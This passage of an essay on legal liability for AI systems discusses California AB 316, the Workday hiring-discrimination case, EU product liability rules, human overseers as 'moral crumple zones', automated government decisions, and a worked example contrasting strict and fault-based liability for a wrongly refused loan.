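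In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm. This rule comes from AB 316, which became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code in January 2026. The rule doesn't by itself make anyone liable. The person suing still has to prove the rest of the claim, and the defendant may still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

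If the research leader lived in California and her colleague sued over the leaked manuscript, AB 316 would bar her from defending herself by saying that the agent acted on its own. She could still argue that the leak was unforeseeable, which is the excuse Matthias thought learning machines would give people. The law therefore closes much less of the responsibility gap than it may seem to.

### The company that sold it

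Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and that all turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he applied. Mobley is Black, is over 40 and has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday for discrimination instead of the employers. Workday answered that it was a software vendor, and that the federal laws he relied on did not cover it.

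In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, let part of the case against Workday proceed, holding that a vendor can count as an employer's "agent" under three anti-discrimination statutes if the employer has delegated a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting applicants. An agent in this sense is someone who acts for another, so the term refers to Workday, not its software. The court found nothing in the statutes that treats a function differently because software performs it.

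Judge Rita Lin supported this with a hypothetical case. A vendor deliberately builds a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and employers buy it without knowing that. The employers don't intend to discriminate, so if the law did not apply to the vendor, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The ruling doesn't make software companies liable for everything their customers do. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes those over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. The court also had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. It dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had alleged no facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. It rejected his claim that Workday was an employment agency because screening applicants is different from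 finding them. His main surviving claim was that the tools disproportionately reject people of his race, people his age or people with disabilities, whatever Workday intended.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed collectively, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. HR Dive reports that in June 2026 she dismissed some other claims but allowed those under California law, even for applicants who live elsewhere. Her reason was that Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in California. In November Workday asked her to break up the group bringing the age claim and to refuse a class action that could cover millions of applicants, according to a Reuters story translated in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent pas intenter d'action collective*. A hearing on the class action is due in March 2027. No court has yet decided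 whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

Workday argues that its customers control their own hiring. If it wins on that ground, the employers would still be liable for any discrimination of their own, but Mobley would have to pursue each one separately and find out how it used the software.

### Defective software in Europe

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is stricter with vendors, though only for some kinds of harm. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use online, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A deployer that only uses a tool is not usually a manufacturer. It can become one by selling the tool under its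 own brand, or by substantially modifying it and putting it back on the market, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the start one day earlier. Products placed on the market before then stay under the 1985 rules.

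Proving a defect in software is difficult for someone who can't see inside it, so courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Germany's version also lets courts demand evidence from suppliers that nobody has sued, although A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) notes that a supplier's refusal does not trigger the presumption. A manufacturer can't escape liability on the grounds that a defect arose after the sale if a software update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused it.

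The directive's main limit is the kind of damage it covers. It applies to death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, it does not cover financial loss without any such damage. Under its recitals, discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability either. It would not have covered the claims of Moffatt, Mobley or the suspended courier.

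A second EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament disagree over whether to revive such rules. Italy has adopted its own. Its Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and a direct claim against the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*.

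### The employee who was watching

An employee who oversees a tool is often the person closest to the harm, with the least say over how the system works. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light led the operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

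This idea only partly fits the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show streaming on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show, but investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the phone had distracted her. They thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so Vasquez had real control, unlike the operators who trusted the light.

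The same investigators found many failures at Uber. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software was also designed to wait one second before braking once it recognised an emergency. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely checked the footage from the cameras that recorded its drivers. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and attributed several contributing failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

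In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. It was reasonable to hold her responsible, because she had failed at her job. But Uber had made that failure more likely by giving her a job in which attention easily drifts and having her do it alone at night with little checking. She was a crumple zone in the sense that she faced criminal consequences and Uber did not.

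Melanie Fink, a legal scholar, warns that the overseers required by the EU's AI Act may become a "liability sponge", blamed for systems they could not really control. The Act places its oversight duties on developers and deployers, and does not itself make overseers personally liable. This gives overseers some protection, but an employer can still discipline an overseer whose name is in the log.

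Some overseers have real power and neglect it. A manager who has the worker's file, an hour to read it and the authority to say no can't claim he was only there to absorb the blame if he signs without looking. Whether an employee deserves blame therefore depends on whether the employer gave her the information, time and authority to review the decision, and the employer should have to show that it did before blaming her. Italy's decree moves in this direction by making it a crime to omit mandatory safeguards and human oversight measures for high-risk AI if the omission endangers life or safety. Both companies and individuals can be held liable.

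### When an official acts through others

Governments dealt with a version of this problem before they had software. In 1943 a British food company, Carltona, challenged the wartime requisition of its factory, arguing that an official had made the decision and the responsible minister had never considered it. The Court of Appeal held that no minister could attend personally to everything, so the official's decision counted in law as the minister's own. The minister had to answer to Parliament for that decision, and would also have to answer for it if he had left an important matter to someone too junior to handle it.

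By the same reasoning, a minister should answer for choosing unsuitable software. The rest of the doctrine applies less clearly to software, because the court was thinking of responsible officials who could exercise judgment. An official who signs in the minister's name can notice that a case is unusual.

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 Australian case, concerned whether an automated letter was a decision. A tax officer had typed details into a system that produced letters from a template. The resulting letter told Mr Pintarich that he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000, which included interest. He paid, but the tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that it had never agreed to waive the remaining interest.

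Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They reasoned that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that nobody had gone through the process of deciding to waive the interest. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, objected that the law has to keep up with how agencies now work, and that anyone who received such a letter would think the tax office had decided something.

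Under the majority's view, Pintarich could not hold the tax office to its letter, whereas Moffatt could hold Air Canada to the consequences of what its chatbot wrote. The legal questions differed, since Moffatt claimed compensation for misleading information and Pintarich claimed that an official had used a legal power. But the majority's reasoning could also make a harmful automated letter harder to challenge, because some laws let courts review only "decisions". Legislators can prevent this by making a computer's output count as the official's decision, as Australian social security law does, so that officials can't disown it merely because no person thought about it.

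### One refused loan

Suppose a bank in the EU uses a vendor's software to assess loan applications. The software confuses an applicant with another woman of the same name who once defaulted. A bank employee confirms the refusal in 40 seconds. The applicant can't complete her purchase of a flat and loses a €20,000 deposit.

| | What could have prevented the loss | How the consequences could reach them |
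|---|---|---|
| Bank | Checking her identity and giving the reviewer enough time | Compensation under data protection law or for negligence; a regulator's fine |
| Vendor | Matching birth dates as well as names | The bank's claim under their contract; possibly her own under data protection law |
| Reviewer | Noticing that the birth dates differed | Discipline by the bank; seldom a lawsuit |

The bank is the obvious party for her to claim against, because it refused the loan and handled inaccurate data about her. The GDPR entitles people to compensation for harm caused by a breach unless the organisation proves that it was in no way responsible. She would still have to show that the mistake cost her the deposit. The bank could dispute that if it would have refused her anyway because of her income.

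The new Product Liability Directive doesn't help her against the vendor, because she lost only money. She might have had a claim if the software had destroyed her family photographs. She has a better chance under data protection law if the bank almost always followed the vendor's score, because such a score counts as a decision in itself under the SCHUFA ruling. *Mobley* would not settle a similar dispute in the United States, because it depended on the wording of employment laws.

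The vendor may have built its tool on another company's model, which would make the error harder to trace. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents widen the gaps between what the model's developer, the system's provider and the deployer know. Nannini and colleagues note that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems cover tools that assess creditworthiness. Once those rules apply, a breach by the vendor or the bank could strengthen her case.

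Whether the bank can fairly discipline the reviewer depends on what her screen showed and how much time she had. If it showed two different birth dates and she had ten minutes for the file, she was careless, and the bank can discipline her. If it showed only a score and a button, the bank had given her a job she could not do. The applicant can claim from the bank in both cases, and shouldn't have to find out first which one applies.

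### What a contract can move

The bank and the vendor can agree in advance how to share such losses. If the bank owes the applicant €20,000, and the contract makes the vendor reimburse the bank for software errors up to one year's fee of €8,000, the bank bears the remaining €12,000, some of which insurance could cover. The applicant is not a party to either arrangement, so she can still demand the full €20,000 from the bank and ask it to explain why she lost her flat.

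A company can also try to pass the cost to its customers. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by an AI agent. Such a clause binds at most the people who agreed to it, so it wouldn't apply to an outsider whose records the agent changed. The law also restricts these clauses. The Product Liability Directive, for example, bars a company from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

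Even a valid liability clause settles only who pays for a loss. If a bank's AI agent sends a client's money to the wrong account, the client may have agreed to bear the loss and still be entitled to ask why the agent had access to the money. This applies the view that people can owe an explanation without being at fault.

### Strict and fault-based liability

Fault-based liability makes a company pay for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. A company under strict liability must pay even if it was careful, although the EU's version still requires a defective product. The two rules give companies different incentives to prevent harm.

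Suppose a bank's tool wrongly refuses 100 people a year, and each loses €2,000. A better identity check would cost the bank €40,000 a year and prevent 60 of these mistakes. Suppose also that a court would consider the check reasonable care and expect nothing more.

| What the bank pays in a year | Fault-based | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone claims; bank has the check | €40,000 | €120,000 |
| Everyone claims; no check | €200,000 | €200,000 |
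| A quarter claim; bank has the check | €40,000 | €60,000 |
| A quarter claim; no check | €50,000 | €50,000 |

If everyone claims, the bank buys the check under both rules. The 40 mistakes that remain cost €80,000, which the applicants bear under the fault-based rule and the bank bears under strict liability. If the tool saves the bank €100,000 a year, it is worth using under the fault-based rule, because the bank pays only €40,000 for the check. Under strict liability the bank would pay €120,000 for the check and the remaining mistakes, so it would go back to human staff. That would be an improvement only if the staff made fewer mistakes than the tool.

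If only a quarter of the victims claim, the bank has less reason to buy the check under strict liability than under a fault rule, because it would still pay for some of the remaining mistakes. But fewer victims would probably succeed under a fault rule, because fault is harder to prove. If only one in eight succeeded, the bank would expect to pay €25,000 without the check and would skip it under either rule. Rules on disclosure and presumptions may therefore matter as much as the choice between strict and fault-based liability.

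Another advantage of strict liability is that it gives companies a financial reason to make human review effective. Under a fault-based rule, a reviewer who signs every refusal can be valuable to the bank even if she never catches a mistake, because her signature helps to show that the bank took care. Under strict liability, her signature doesn't reduce what the bank owes, so the bank has a financial reason to employ her only if she prevents wrong refusals. It then also has a reason to give her the birth dates and the time to compare them.
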